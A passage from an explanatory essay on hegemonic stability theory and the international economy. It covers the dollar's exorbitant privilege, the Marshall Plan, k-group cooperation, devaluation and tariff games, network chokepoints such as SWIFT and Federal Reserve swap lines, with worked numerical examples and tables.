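The update's estimate of the average for the whole period ranges from 1.5 to 2.7 points, depending on how one treats the mismatch between official records of financial flows and official records of holdings. On its preferred figures, the United States gained much less under Bretton Woods than French critics supposed, and more than twice as much after it stopped promising to exchange dollars for gold. Since the privilege grew after the promise ended, it can hardly have been a payment for keeping that promise.

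The crisis losses also differ from the help Kindleberger wanted a stabilizer to give. The Federal Reserve chose to lend dollars to foreign central banks in 2008, but this transfer happened without a decision in Washington, because American investors held assets that fell in value and foreigners held assets that did not. Gourinchas and Rey report that Britain, Russia, Brazil and the emerging economies of Asia gained the most, while the euro area and Switzerland lost alongside the United States. Only holders of the safe assets receive the insurance. Between 1995 and 2019, most developing economies neither earned an excess return in normal times nor received a transfer in crises.

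Countries that are not hegemons can also earn such a return. *Perspectives on Japan's continuing exorbitant privilege* (Rogoff and Tashiro, 2025) reports that Japan has persistently earned more on its foreign assets than it pays on its liabilities, partly because it can issue large amounts of safe government debt. The paper also notes renewed doubt about the size of the dollar's privilege, and even about whether it is positive.

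Recent figures explain that doubt. At the end of June 2026, Americans owned $46.97 trillion of assets abroad and owed foreigners $69.39 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *International Investment Position* (2026). The gap of $22.42 trillion is about 70 per cent of American GDP. For decades the United States still received more income from abroad than it paid out, but the Bureau's *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (2026) shows that this balance moved out of surplus in the first quarter of 2026. One quarter is too short to establish a trend.

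Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025), in *The End of Privilege*, attribute most of the deterioration in the US net foreign asset position up to 2023 to a sharp rise in the value of American companies. Foreigners own many of these companies' shares, so the rise increased what the United States owes. The American Economic Association's *Understanding the US net foreign asset position* (2025) concludes that the privilege "has ended". This loss arose because foreign investors profited from American shares, not because the United States was stabilizing anything. The Americans who owned most of the shares also profited.

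A narrower measure of what the United States gains from the dollar counts only safe assets. Investors accept a lower return on dollar bonds because they can sell them quickly or use them as security for loans. *Dollar Erosion* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts this discount at about 2 per cent a year. Foreign holdings of such assets, minus similar American claims on foreigners, are worth about half of American GDP, so the United States saves about 1 per cent of GDP a year. That is roughly the share of GDP it spent each year on Marshall grants.

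In their model, complete loss of this status would raise American interest rates by 0.9 percentage points after inflation and reduce the dollar's real value by 8.8 per cent. NBER's *Valuing the Dollar's Reserve Currency Status* (2026) puts the total loss at about $18 trillion, or 60 per cent of GDP, and more under forward-looking assumptions, while the abstract by Jiang and colleagues puts it at roughly a full year's GDP. The estimates differ largely because they value future income differently. A benefit that stays at 1 per cent of GDP for ever is worth 60 per cent of GDP today if the discount rate is about 1.7 percentage points above the economy's growth rate, and 100 per cent if it is one point above.

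Americans do not share the benefit equally. Cheap borrowing helps the government and other issuers of safe dollar debt, but the demand for dollars strengthens the currency, which hurts exporters. Stephen Miran, an economic adviser to Trump, has called this a burden that the United States bears for the world. His description fits a factory that loses orders because of the strong dollar, but the estimates by Jiang and colleagues point to a net gain for the country as a whole.

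That gain is shrinking. Foreigners held about 45 per cent of American public debt in the mid-2010s and hold about 30 per cent now. The discount on one-year Treasury debt relative to comparable euro assets disappeared in the summer of 2024. It fell further when the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, although it had usually risen in earlier periods of turmoil. Private dollar assets have kept more of their appeal, so investors seem to doubt the American government's debt more than they doubt the dollar.

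Gourinchas and Rey see a new version of Triffin's problem. As the American economy shrinks relative to the rest of the world, other countries want more insurance from it than it can easily provide. Those countries no longer have to worry about the price of gold, but if they came to expect a sharp fall in the dollar, they might all try to sell at once.

### Economic size or the Soviet threat?

American conduct after 1945 fits Kindleberger's theory well, but rivalry with the Soviet Union could also explain it. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look for times when the United States was already dominant but not yet worried about the Soviet Union.

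After the First World War, the United States had the world's largest economy and its allies owed it large war debts. It sent no official delegation to the 1922 Genoa conference on monetary reconstruction, largely because success there seemed to require American concessions on the debts. After the Second World War, it gave money away. This contrast suggests that size alone was not enough to make it supply a collective good. The Soviet threat was one difference between the two periods, but the United States was also more dominant in 1945 than in 1922, and its officials had seen what happened in the 1930s.

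In 1944, with the Soviet Union still an ally, the United States refused to risk more than $2.75 billion on the Fund, and it expected to get that money back. Four years later, it began giving away more than four times as much, although its share of the world economy had not grown. By then, relations with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Washington had learned that Europe's dollar shortage was much worse than White's plan had allowed for. Both changes became clear in 1947, so the timing does not show which of them led to the increase in aid.

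The United States fought in Korea for security reasons, and its spending there helped end the dollar shortage as a side effect. This resembles the joint-product model of NATO.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union also helps explain why the United States built an open market among its allies but restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. The security version of hegemonic stability theory predicts this pattern.

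The Cold War explains the institutions less well. American officials had planned the International Monetary Fund before the Cold War began, and they also wanted to break up the preferential trading systems that shut out American exports. These were ordinary economic aims for a country with the most competitive industry in the world. The United States wrote rules, lowered tariffs and risked a limited sum to pursue them, but there is little sign that it would have given away billions for the same reasons.

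Asking what fraction of the Marshall Plan the Cold War explains may therefore be a mistake. Suppose European recovery was worth $8 billion to the United States in trade and $6 billion in security. Neither benefit alone would have justified spending $11.6 billion, but the two together would. In Olson's terms, the Soviet threat raised the value of the good to the largest member without making that member any larger. This may have turned a group that would have waited into one in which one member paid.

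Despite its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the United States stopped paying for some of what it had supplied. In 1971, with the Cold War far from over and American troops still in West Germany, Nixon gave up the promise to sell gold once it threatened to drain the country's remaining reserves.

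## Is a single dominant power necessary for cooperation?

By the mid-1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner believed the United States had lost its dominance, and they expected the world economy to become less open and less stable. Exchange rates and oil prices did become less stable, but trade kept growing faster than output. Critics concluded that countries can cooperate without a dominant power.

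Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, quotes Keohane's summary of the theory that dominance by one country best supports "strong international regimes whose rules are relatively precise and well obeyed". A regime is a set of rules on a subject such as trade or exchange rates, along with any organisation that applies them. Keohane's summary does not specify whether the dominant country helps to found a regime, to run it, or to sustain it for decades. These are separate claims, since the United States could have been essential to the International Monetary Fund in 1944 but no longer needed by 1984.

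### Can a few large countries replace one?

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that hegemonic stability theory works only if states cannot act collectively. If they can, a few of them may be able to do together what the hegemon did alone. Theorists call the smallest set of members that would gain from supplying the good together, even if all the others free ride, a k-group, and in a privileged group k is 1.

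Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline may leave the group better off, with a fairer distribution of the gains. Olson's algebra shows how this could happen. Suppose four countries share a good that works like the embankment on the river plain. T units are worth 20√T to the group and cost T plus a start-up cost of 39, instead of the earlier 10. One country gets 70 per cent of the benefit and the others get 10 per cent each. The large country does best by supplying 49 units, which are worth 98 to it and cost 88.

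Now suppose that two of the small countries catch up, so that three countries each get 30 per cent of the benefit and the fourth still gets 10. None of the three would pay alone, and no two of them would gain by paying together, because their best choice would be 36 units, worth 72 to them at a cost of 75. But all three together would supply 81 units, worth 162 to them, at a cost of 120. If they split the bill equally, each pays 40 for a benefit of 54.

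| | One dominant country | Three equal leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Units supplied | 49 | 81 |
| Net gain of the former hegemon | 10 | 14 |
| Net gain of each rising country | 14 | 14 |
| Net gain of the small country | 14 | 18 |
| Net gain of the whole group | 52 | 60 |

The supply rises because the three leaders together receive 90 per cent of the benefit and count all of it when they decide how much to buy, whereas the dominant country counted only its own 70 per cent.

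Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's defence of this conclusion was ill-founded, but they reached a similar one with a different model. They added that the hegemon may gain from its decline. In their example, the former hegemon has a smaller stake in the good but is better off because two other countries now help to pay for it.

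The example works because none of the three leaders can free-ride. If one refuses, the other two will not go ahead. A k-group is most reliable when it needs every member in this way. If the start-up cost were only 10, any two leaders could profitably supply 36 units, and the third would gain 36 without contributing, compared with only about 24 if it joined them. Each would therefore hope to be the one left out, which is Kindleberger's worry about medium-sized states.

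*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that great powers can act as a "group hegemon" in a crisis because together they have enough power and enough at stake. But the group also needs an institutional arrangement that shapes how its members behave. The Group of Seven, a club of large industrial democracies, is a possible example of such a group.

### Why a large country may be a poor enforcer

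In the devaluation game described earlier, a small country devalued and a large one put up with it. Two equal countries did not devalue, but only because neither would have gained from it. Eichengreen also considered what happens when devaluing is attractive enough to tempt equal countries.

Suppose a devaluation shifts 6 units of output to the country that devalues. As before, each devaluation also causes disruption, with a total loss of 10 units that the two countries share in proportion to their size. If both devalue, the shifts cancel out and the loss from disruption doubles.

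| Gain or loss | Two equal countries | Small country (10%) and large country (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first devalues | First +1, second −11 | Small +5, large −15 |
| Both devalue | First −10, second −10 | Small −2, large −18 |

If the countries are equal and the first devalues, the second loses 11 by doing nothing and 10 by retaliating, so it retaliates. The first country can foresee this, so it does not devalue. If the first country is small and the second is large, the large one loses 15 by doing nothing and 18 by retaliating, so it does nothing and the small country gains 5. As in the earlier version, the large country would do better to pay the small one not to devalue.

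Adding more countries of equal size does not change the result. With three countries, each bears only a third of the disruption, so each is more tempted to devalue but also more willing to retaliate. Payments between countries are a greater danger to a system of equals, because a country may threaten to devalue in the hope that the others will pay it not to.

Eichengreen was cautious about applying the game to real countries. Retaliation deters only governments that expect it, and governments may misjudge how much another country minds losing output. Small countries also tend to depend more on trade, so monetary disruption may hurt them more than their size suggests. In the game, the small country would not devalue if it lost 7 from the disruption instead of 1.

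A dominant country adds some stability, because it gains little from devaluing its own currency and so has less reason to leave the system. But if it does leave, it is more likely than a small country to drive others out. The game therefore supports only a weak version of the theory, in which the hegemon follows the rules but cannot be relied on to make others follow them.

### Few members or many?

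Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modelled states that repeatedly contribute to a collective good. In each period, the largest state chooses the members of a coalition and asks each for the same level of effort. Effort is equally burdensome for every member, but it produces more in a large country than in a small one. If a member shirks, the whole coalition stops contributing for a fixed number of periods.

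A small country's effort adds little to the good, so the country has less reason to agree when the leader demands a lot. The more the leader asks for, the larger a country must be before it is willing to take part. A leader that wants a coalition to do more may therefore have to accept fewer members.

The leader must also convince members that it would stop work, since it could instead expel the shirker and carry on with the rest. Stopping makes sense only if the shirker's future contributions are worth more than what the leader loses during the stoppage. In one example, the stoppage lasts two periods and states value each period 1 per cent less than the one before. The threat is then credible only against members whose contribution is at least 2 per cent of the leader's net gain in each period.

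A larger leader produces more of the good and so loses more by stopping, which makes its threat to stop too weak to keep the smallest members in the coalition. This helps explain the model's main result, that a very large leader forms a narrower coalition than a smaller leader does and demands more from it. The larger leader is also more likely to build institutions but less likely to choose rules that let everyone share in the benefits. Participation generally rises as a hegemon declines.

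These results depend on the leader asking every member for the same effort. Stone and his co-authors acknowledge that every country would take part if the leader could set a separate quota for each. They defend their assumption by arguing that most agreements rely on general rules, such as an equal percentage cut in tariffs, because haggling over individual quotas takes time and resources. The model therefore applies poorly where governments can easily negotiate separate terms.

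### Why institutions can outlast their founder

Keohane accepted that a dominant power can help to found a regime. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), he explained that members who are large relative to the group have more reason than small ones to supply collective goods and to organise their supply. But in *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that cooperation could continue after American dominance had ended, because the institutions it left behind make cooperation easier.

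Institutions reduce the time and effort that bargaining takes. The 23 countries that founded the GATT would have needed 253 separate treaties, one for each pair, and the 166 members of its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), would need 13,695. Governments that share a set of rules also know what others expect of them, even if nobody can force them to comply.

Institutions also make it easier to catch governments that cheat. Suppose cooperation earns each country 10 a year, and a country that secretly breaks the rules earns 15. When the others find out, they cut it off for two years, and it loses 20. If they take five years to notice, the country gains 25 by cheating, which is more than it loses. If an organisation collects figures and exposes the cheating after one year, the country gains only 5 and still loses 20. No hegemon has to punish anyone in this example, but the other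 members must be willing to cut off the country that cheated.

Keohane later recalled that the idea came to him in December 1979, after he heard Kindleberger lecture on transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing agreements. *Mysterious case of vanishing hegemony or is Mark Twain really dead* describes Keohane's book as the most sophisticated version of hegemonic stability theory. That description fits if the theory explains how regimes begin, but not if it claims that they need a hegemon to survive.

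Kindleberger replied to the book in a review, *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* (1986). As the title suggests, he contrasted leadership by a strong state with cooperation that continues largely out of habit. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) notes that he also "railed against" the word "hegemony".

Kindleberger's account of 1931 suggests a stronger objection to Keohane. Rules and habits may be enough in an ordinary year, but in a panic somebody has to risk a great deal of money within days. An institution can do this only if its members have already given it the money or will supply it at once. For this reason, Webb and Krasner argued that the real test of leadership comes in a crisis, and that years of smooth cooperation may not test Kindleberger's theory.

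### Why starting is harder than continuing

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why regimes may need a hegemon at the start. In its model, countries prefer different policies but gain more from trade when their policies match. A country therefore has more reason to adopt a common policy when more countries have already adopted it.

Suppose ten small countries each have to give up something worth 6 to adopt a common standard. Each adopter gains 1 for every other small country that adopts it, so no country wants to go first. Now add a hegemon that already uses the standard, and suppose matching it is worth 7 to each small country. Every small country then adopts the standard, even if it expects no other small country to do so.

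If the hegemon later abandons the standard, each small country still gains 9 from matching the other nine, more than the 6 it gives up, so the standard survives without the country that made it possible. But if four small countries also leave, those that remain gain only 5 each and have reason to leave as well. Such a regime can look secure for years and then collapse quickly.

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, the world's largest economy chooses between a trading system based on rules and one based on power, in which it uses its size to get better terms. A true hegemon prefers rules, because smaller countries would otherwise stay away for fear of exploitation. A leader with a smaller advantage would gain more from the power-based system in the short run, but may keep the rules it inherited because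 it expects to lose its lead one day.

Suppose a leader that abandons the rules gains 5 a year while it leads and loses 8 a year once another country takes over. If it expects to lead for ten of the next thirty years, it would gain 50 and lose 160, so it keeps the rules. If it expects to lead for twenty-five of them, it would gain 125 and lose only 40, so it abandons them. A declining leader is therefore more likely to abandon the rules if it believes its decline is temporary than if it accepts the decline.

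How hard it is to restore the rules also matters. If it is very easy, leaders drop the rules when it suits them and later hegemons bring them back. Not even a hegemon will establish rules that are very hard to restore. Rules can last only if restoring them is neither very easy nor very hard, leaders care enough about the future, and the lead changes hands often enough.

In the basic model, only the leading country can choose the system, so the model offers little evidence on whether a k-group could found one. In an extension with several smaller leaders, a group can establish rules by sharing the cost. Rules are easier to sustain there than with two large leaders, which are more tempted to exploit their market power.

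### Does trade open up when one country dominates?

In his 1976 article, Krasner compared the distribution of power with the openness of world trade since the early nineteenth century. He measured openness by trade as a share of national income, tariff levels, and the concentration of trade within regions. His theory fitted three of his six periods.

| Period | World trade | Leading country | Does the theory fit? |
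|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–79 | Opening | Britain rising | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Closing somewhat | Britain declining | Yes |
| 1900–13 | Opening again | Britain still declining | No |
| 1918–39 | Closing | United States largest, but not leading | No |
| 1945–60 | Opening | United States dominant | Yes |
| 1960–mid-1970s | Still open | United States declining | No |

Krasner explained the cases that did not fit the theory by a time lag. Governments and industries get used to a policy, and it often takes a crisis to change it. Britain therefore kept its market open after it had lost its lead, and the United States was slow to open its own. The explanation is plausible, but a theory with lags of unknown length can fit almost any record. Webb and Krasner admitted in 1989 that nobody had yet studied the lags systematically.

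Even in the periods that fit the theory, the leading country may have done less to bring about cooperation than it appears. By 1982, as Keohane noted, researchers including the political scientist Timothy McKeown had begun to question whether Britain had really been a hegemon. McKeown later argued that Britain had put little pressure on other European countries to lower their tariffs. If he was right, Britain's use of its power did not cause the free trade of the mid-nineteenth century, even though Britain was powerful at the time.

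Broner and colleagues have since tested the theory on a much larger dataset of about 77,000 treaties that countries signed between 1800 and 2020. They take a treaty as a sign that governments have aligned their policies. Powerful countries sign a disproportionate number of treaties, and treaty-making tends to shift towards rising powers. For example, South American countries turned from Britain to the United States in the late nineteenth century, and much of the world has turned from the United States towards China in recent decades.

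Countries that sign more treaties with each other also trade more with each other, even after accounting for tariffs and trade agreements. The treaties tend to come first. In Eastern Europe, for example, a surge of treaties after 1990 preceded the region's return to world trade.

A powerful country has business almost everywhere, so it would sign many treaties even if it did nothing to help others cooperate. Broner and colleagues also found that when two countries have each signed many treaties with the same hegemon, they do more business together than one would expect from the treaties between them. This is better evidence for the theory, because it suggests that the hegemon's rules make it easier for third countries to deal with one another. It does not rule out that two or three leading countries could have provided similar rules.

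### How much did the leaders of the monetary system lead?

Britain officially adopted the gold standard in 1821, but for about fifty years almost no other country joined it. The United States and France based their currencies on both gold and silver, and Britain's dominance did not lead them to change.

They changed their minds because the price of silver fell. From 1814 to 1870 the London price had stayed within two percentage points of its starting level. Then new silver mines opened in Nevada and elsewhere, and the price fell by 15 per cent between 1871 and 1881 and by 25 per cent by 1891. A country that went on coining silver risked serious inflation. Germany moved to gold in 1871, and nearly all the countries that had used both metals followed.

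Other countries had good reason to choose gold, as Britain had, because Britain was the main source of foreign capital and trade credit. But they adapted the standard as they liked. The central banks of France, Belgium and Switzerland kept the right to pay in silver, and France often charged extra for gold. Eichengreen concluded that Britain influenced the system mainly by example.

Britain shaped the next system more deliberately, though it was weaker by then. British proposals became the basis of the monetary resolutions at the Genoa conference of 1922, to which the United States sent no official delegation. The resolutions encouraged governments to take gold coins out of circulation and to hold some of their reserves in foreign currency. The central banks never held the meeting meant to put these measures into effect, but many countries adopted them on their own. In Eichengreen's view,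 "planning and effort were substitutes, to some extent, for economic power".

The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 is stronger evidence that a dominant power helps to found a regime, even though the United States had to compromise with Britain. Together, the three cases suggest that a hegemon can speed up agreement and shape it in its own favour, but that countries sometimes agree on common rules without one.

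Once a system is running, a dominant country can help without forcing anyone if the others mainly want to coordinate, much as drivers care less about which side of the road they use than about all using the same one. Before 1914, the Bank of England's interest rate gave other central banks a common signal to follow, and the dollar later played a similar part. But such a signal is of little use to countries that want different policies, as many did between the wars.

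### Did cooperation decline after 1971?

If an open world economy needs a hegemon, trade and investment should have suffered as the United States became less dominant. Webb and Krasner gathered the figures in this table. Trade means exports plus imports, and the OECD is an organisation of mostly rich industrial countries.

| | 1952–53 | 1970 | 1980 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output as % of OECD output | 57.7 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 39.8 |
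| US trade as % of GDP | 9.8 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| West German trade as % of GDP | 29.4 | 40.1 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| French trade as % of GDP | 28.6 | 32.2 | 44.3 | 41.6 |
| Japanese trade as % of GDP | 23.2 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 21.6 |

Expensive oil inflated the trade figures for 1980, which partly explains why some of them fell afterwards. But the volume of trade, which excludes price changes, grew about 40 per cent faster than output in both the 1970s and the 1980s. Finance opened up even more, as international bank credit rose from $122 billion in 1972 to $1,485 billion in 1985 and governments removed many capital controls.

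Governments also kept making agreements. In the late 1970s, the Tokyo Round of trade talks cut tariffs among rich countries so far that they no longer held back much trade. The round also produced codes on other trade barriers, but only the countries that signed them were entitled to the benefits, so members had made part of a collective good excludable.

Between 1980 and 1983, the share of manufactured imports subject to non-tariff restrictions rose from 6 to 13 per cent in the United States and from 11 to 15 per cent in the European Economic Community. Webb and Krasner could not tell whether these restrictions did more harm than the tariffs they had replaced, because nobody had comparable figures for the 1950s.

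The theory's best evidence from this period comes from oil. Arab exporters tried to cut off supplies after the Middle East war of 1967 and failed, because the United States had spare wells and could increase production. By 1973 the United States had become an importer with no spare capacity, and the embargo worked. American spare capacity had protected every oil importer, and no other country or group replaced it in time.

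How much the rest of the record damages the theory depends on how far one thinks American power declined. The American share of OECD output fell steeply until about 1970 and then barely moved. In the 1980s the United States was still far larger than any rival, and its lead was greater than Britain's had been at its peak. A defender of the theory can therefore argue that the hegemon never disappeared. But Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner said in the 1970s that it had, and the theory cannot be disproved if one decides who counts as a hegemon after seeing the outcome.

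The critics' claim that cooperation does not need a dominant power is harder to defend for financial crises. When several developing countries could not pay their debts in the early 1980s, the United States supplied emergency loans and kept its market open. In 2008, the Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks. The rich countries had shared the cost of defending currencies in the 1960s, so joint rescues are possible. But no large panic since 1971 has shown whether the other rich countries could manage a rescue without American help.

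In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled that he had expected the United States to become less willing to invest in leadership as well as less able to make and enforce the rules. The forty years after 1971 provide much more evidence on whether cooperation can survive a loss of relative power than on whether it can survive a loss of willingness to lead.

### What happens when the United States leaves?

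US withdrawals from particular institutions show more directly what happens without the United States. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, counted 115 withdrawals between 1945 and 2020, including cases in which the United States remained a member but stopped paying, or signed an agreement but never ratified it.

Heinkelmann-Wild compared each institution in the ten years before and the ten years after the withdrawal, or in as many of those years as the records covered. An institution counted as resilient if its members stayed, remained committed to its rules or filled any gap in its budget, and kept meeting. About 65 per cent of the institutions counted as resilient, including 80 per cent of formal organisations and 55 per cent of agreements without an organisation behind them.

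This difference fits Keohane's view that institutions help sustain cooperation. Institutions with precise rules, a large secretariat and powers to monitor members or settle disputes were more likely to survive. Those that included a larger number of powerful countries besides the United States were also more likely to survive, as Snidal's argument would suggest. Each additional power raised the estimated chance of survival by about 2.5 percentage points.

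An institution was about 29 percentage points less likely to survive if the United States was essential to its purpose or tried to undermine it from outside. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, for example, it put pressure on the remaining members, and Iran stopped complying. The Paris Agreement on climate change fared better after the first American withdrawal, and its members strengthened its provisions.

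The survival rate may make American leadership look less important than it is. An institution can keep its members and hold meetings while achieving little. The United States may also be more likely to leave institutions that matter less to it, and those may be the easiest for others to sustain. In most of these cases, the United States still supported many other institutions, so other governments had to replace only a small part of what it supplied.

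World trade is a harder test. The United States remains in the WTO but has started trade wars with all its major partners, and the organisation has been unable to stop it. Other members can still apply the rules among themselves. Carvalho and his co-authors considered a WTO that excludes a disruptive leader, and found that it might be more stable because no remaining member would have as much market power. But its members would gain less from trade, and some might decide the rules were no longer worth keeping.

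## When does a dominant power exploit its position?

A state strong enough to stabilize the world economy can also use its strength to take from weaker states. In a 1981 article, Kindleberger called these two uses leadership and dominance. He took the concept of dominance from the French economist François Perroux, who held that a country dominates its neighbours if they have to take account of what it does while it can ignore what they do. A leader persuades other countries to act against their short-run interests for the sake of a collective good, and bears much of the cost itself. Kindleberger admitted that leaders also bribe and pressure their followers, but he thought the world had more to fear from free riders than from too much power.

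Snidal made a similar distinction within hegemonic stability theory. In the benevolent version, the hegemon provides the collective good at its own expense. In the coercive version, which he found in Gilpin's work, it makes weaker states contribute, much as a government taxes its citizens.

Suppose Anna, who owns most of the river plain, becomes strong enough to send Ben and Clara a bill for the embankment.

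| Net gain | Anna pays for 36 metres | Anna builds 100 metres and charges Ben 45, Clara 27 | Anna builds 100 metres and charges Ben 60, Clara 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 26 | 82 | 110 |
| Ben | 30 | 5 | −10 |
| Clara | 18 | 3 | −10 |
| Whole group | 74 | 90 | 90 |

Anna builds a longer embankment when she can coerce her neighbours, because she can then collect most of what each extra metre is worth to them. The smaller bill leaves Ben and Clara with only a tenth of their benefit. They would much rather ride free, but they are still better off than with no embankment. The larger bill leaves them worse off than having no embankment. People may disagree about whether the smaller bill is exploitation, but the larger one clearly is.

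### Why a large country can profit from a tariff

Some versions of the theory treat free trade as the collective good that a hegemon supplies. The political scientist John Conybeare rejected this idea in 1984, because countries can be shut out of a market. A large country can also make itself richer by restricting trade, which a small one cannot do. If Conybeare was right, the hegemon has more reason than any other country to abandon free trade.

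A country that buys much of the world's output of a good can lower the price by buying less, and a tariff makes it buy less. The most profitable tariff for the country as a whole is

t = 1/ε,

where ε is the elasticity of foreign export supply, the percentage by which foreigners cut their exports when the price they receive falls by 1 per cent.

Suppose a large country makes no bicycles and imports 30 million a year at $90 each. It imposes a duty of $20 per bicycle. Foreign makers absorb half of the duty by cutting their price to $80, so buyers pay $100 and imports fall to 20 million. The treasury collects $400 million. Buyers lose $250 million because they pay more and buy fewer bicycles. The country therefore gains $150 million, while the foreign makers lose $250 million. At the new price ε is 4, so the formula gives a tariff of 25 per cent, which is $20 on an $80 bicycle.

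If a small country bought fewer bicycles, the makers would sell the rest elsewhere at the same price. So its ε is practically infinite, and its best tariff is zero.

If the exporting country is just as large and retaliates with a similar tariff, each country gains $150 million from its own tariff and loses $250 million from the other's, so both end up $100 million worse off. But Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, cites the economist Harry Johnson, who showed in the 1950s that a country with much more market power than its partner can do better in a tariff war than under free trade. For example, if retaliation cost the large country only $100 million, it would still be $50 million ahead.

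### What restrains a leader

Gowa thought Conybeare and other critics had overstated their case. She compared the hegemon to a dominant firm that keeps its price below the most profitable level to avoid attracting competitors. A hegemon that charges the optimal tariff gives other countries a reason to find substitutes, trade more with one another or form a bloc large enough to retaliate. If it looks far enough ahead, it may forgo the tariff. Gowa acknowledged that the comparison is weakened because competitors can guess why the firm keeps its price low and may enter the market anyway.

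The case for a tariff weakens over time because ε grows. A bicycle maker cannot find new customers immediately, but within ten years it can serve other markets or make something else. If ε rises from 4 to 20, the best tariff falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent.

*Tariffs with Dynamic Supply Response* analyses a problem that a government may face if it thinks only of the next few years. The government would like foreign manufacturers to expect a low tariff, so that they build many factories, and then to tax them heavily once the factories are running. Manufacturers who foresee this build fewer factories. Unless the government can commit to a tariff in advance, it ends up with a short-sighted one that may leave its own country worse off than free trade.

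Britain may have given up little by choosing free trade in the nineteenth century. Gowa reports an estimate by the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey that Britain lost at most 4 per cent of national income by not charging the optimal tariff. Irwin put the loss at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and much less later. He found that Britain gained overall once he counted the tariff cuts its example had encouraged abroad, though nobody can be sure how many it inspired.

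Institutions can make a leader's restraint more believable. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that a state that has just won a major war knows its lead may not last, while weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. If the victor accepts rules that limit its own freedom and gives weaker states a say, they have more reason to join an order that will still serve the victor's interests when it is less powerful. Democratic institutions at home help too, because foreigners can see how the government makes decisions and try to influence them.

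Critics such as the political scientist Randall Schweller doubted that international rules restrain a great power when its interests are at stake. The history of the WTO's appeals body supports their view. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and by the end of 2019 the body could no longer hear cases. A government that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

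A rival power can also restrain a leader, because mistreated followers can turn to the rival. But rivalry may push tariffs up. Becko, Grossman and Helpman (2025) modelled large countries that want smaller ones' political allegiance as well as economic gains. In their model, the best tariff is higher than the standard formula gives, probably because a high normal tariff makes an exemption more valuable to a country that agrees to align. Carvalho and colleagues note that in a version of the model fitted to data, trade is less open with two great powers than with one.

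### Networks that others cannot easily leave

A tariff can hurt foreigners only as much as they depend on one country's customers. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a deeper dependence on the few hubs that carry much of the world's finance and communication. These hubs form because people gain by joining the network that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect.

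One of their main examples is SWIFT, a service based in Belgium that banks use to send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks in 2012, when both the United States and the European Union were imposing sanctions on Iran. It did so again in 2018 under American pressure, despite objections from European governments. Those governments set up their own channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction, and they closed it in 2023. The United States has since used a similar chokepoint in technology to restrict exports of advanced chips.

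The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have modelled how a hegemon uses such threats, and one of their main points is that it gains by combining them. Suppose a small country would lose 10 if the hegemon cut it off from a payment network, and 8 if the hegemon closed its market. The hegemon could extract at most 10 from the country with one of these threats, but up to 18 with both.

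The small country can protect itself in advance. Suppose it spends 3 on an alternative payment system, which reduces its loss from exclusion from 10 to 5. The hegemon can then extract only 13, so the country loses 16 in total instead of 18. Both would do better if the hegemon could promise never to demand more than 15 and the small country believed it. The small country would then have no reason to build the alternative, and the hegemon would get 15 instead of 13.

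When many countries protect themselves this way, each makes the shared network less useful to the others. Clayton and his co-authors therefore expect the world's financial and trading system to fragment more than is good for its members as a group.

They also find that a hegemon's power rises steeply as its share of a service approaches 100 per cent. Suppose a country's costs rise in inverse proportion to the share of providers it can still use. A hegemon that controls 95 per cent of providers can raise the country's costs twentyfold by cutting it off, compared with tenfold if it controls 90 per cent. A small rival to the dollar system could therefore weaken American threats a good deal, even if few people used it in ordinary times.

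### Who got dollars in a panic?

The Federal Reserve's swap lines are among the best recent examples of Kindleberger's kind of leadership. The Fed uses them to lend dollars to foreign central banks against their own currencies, and the two central banks later reverse the exchange at the same rate. In the meantime, the foreign central bank lends the dollars to commercial banks in its own country and bears the loss if one of them fails.

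By the end of October 2008, the Federal Reserve had opened swap lines to 14 central banks, and its lending through them peaked at about $580 billion that December. Most of the borrowers were in rich countries, but Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea could each draw up to $30 billion. The Federal Reserve turned down others, including Iceland, Indonesia and Peru. The economists Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found that American banks' exposure to the four emerging economies was the most important factor in the Federal Reserve's decision to choose them.

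In March 2020, the Federal Reserve again offered swap lines to the same 14 central banks, and lending peaked at about $450 billion. Turkey sought a line but did not get one. The Federal Reserve also let other central banks borrow dollars against their holdings of American government bonds, which was little use to those with few bonds.

The loans cost the United States little, and they also helped countries without a swap line, because a collapse of the European banks would have hurt borrowers everywhere. But the United States acted more like Olson's large member than like a benevolent ruler. The Federal Reserve helped most where a failure would have hurt American banks, and countries that mattered less to those banks had to seek loans elsewhere.

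In October 2025, the US Treasury agreed to provide Argentina with up to $20 billion through a swap, with political conditions attached. Before Argentina's congressional election, Trump said that the United States would not be generous if President Javier Milei's side lost. Kindleberger wanted a lender of last resort to stop panics that threaten the whole system, and making the loan depend on an election is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

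### Miran's bill

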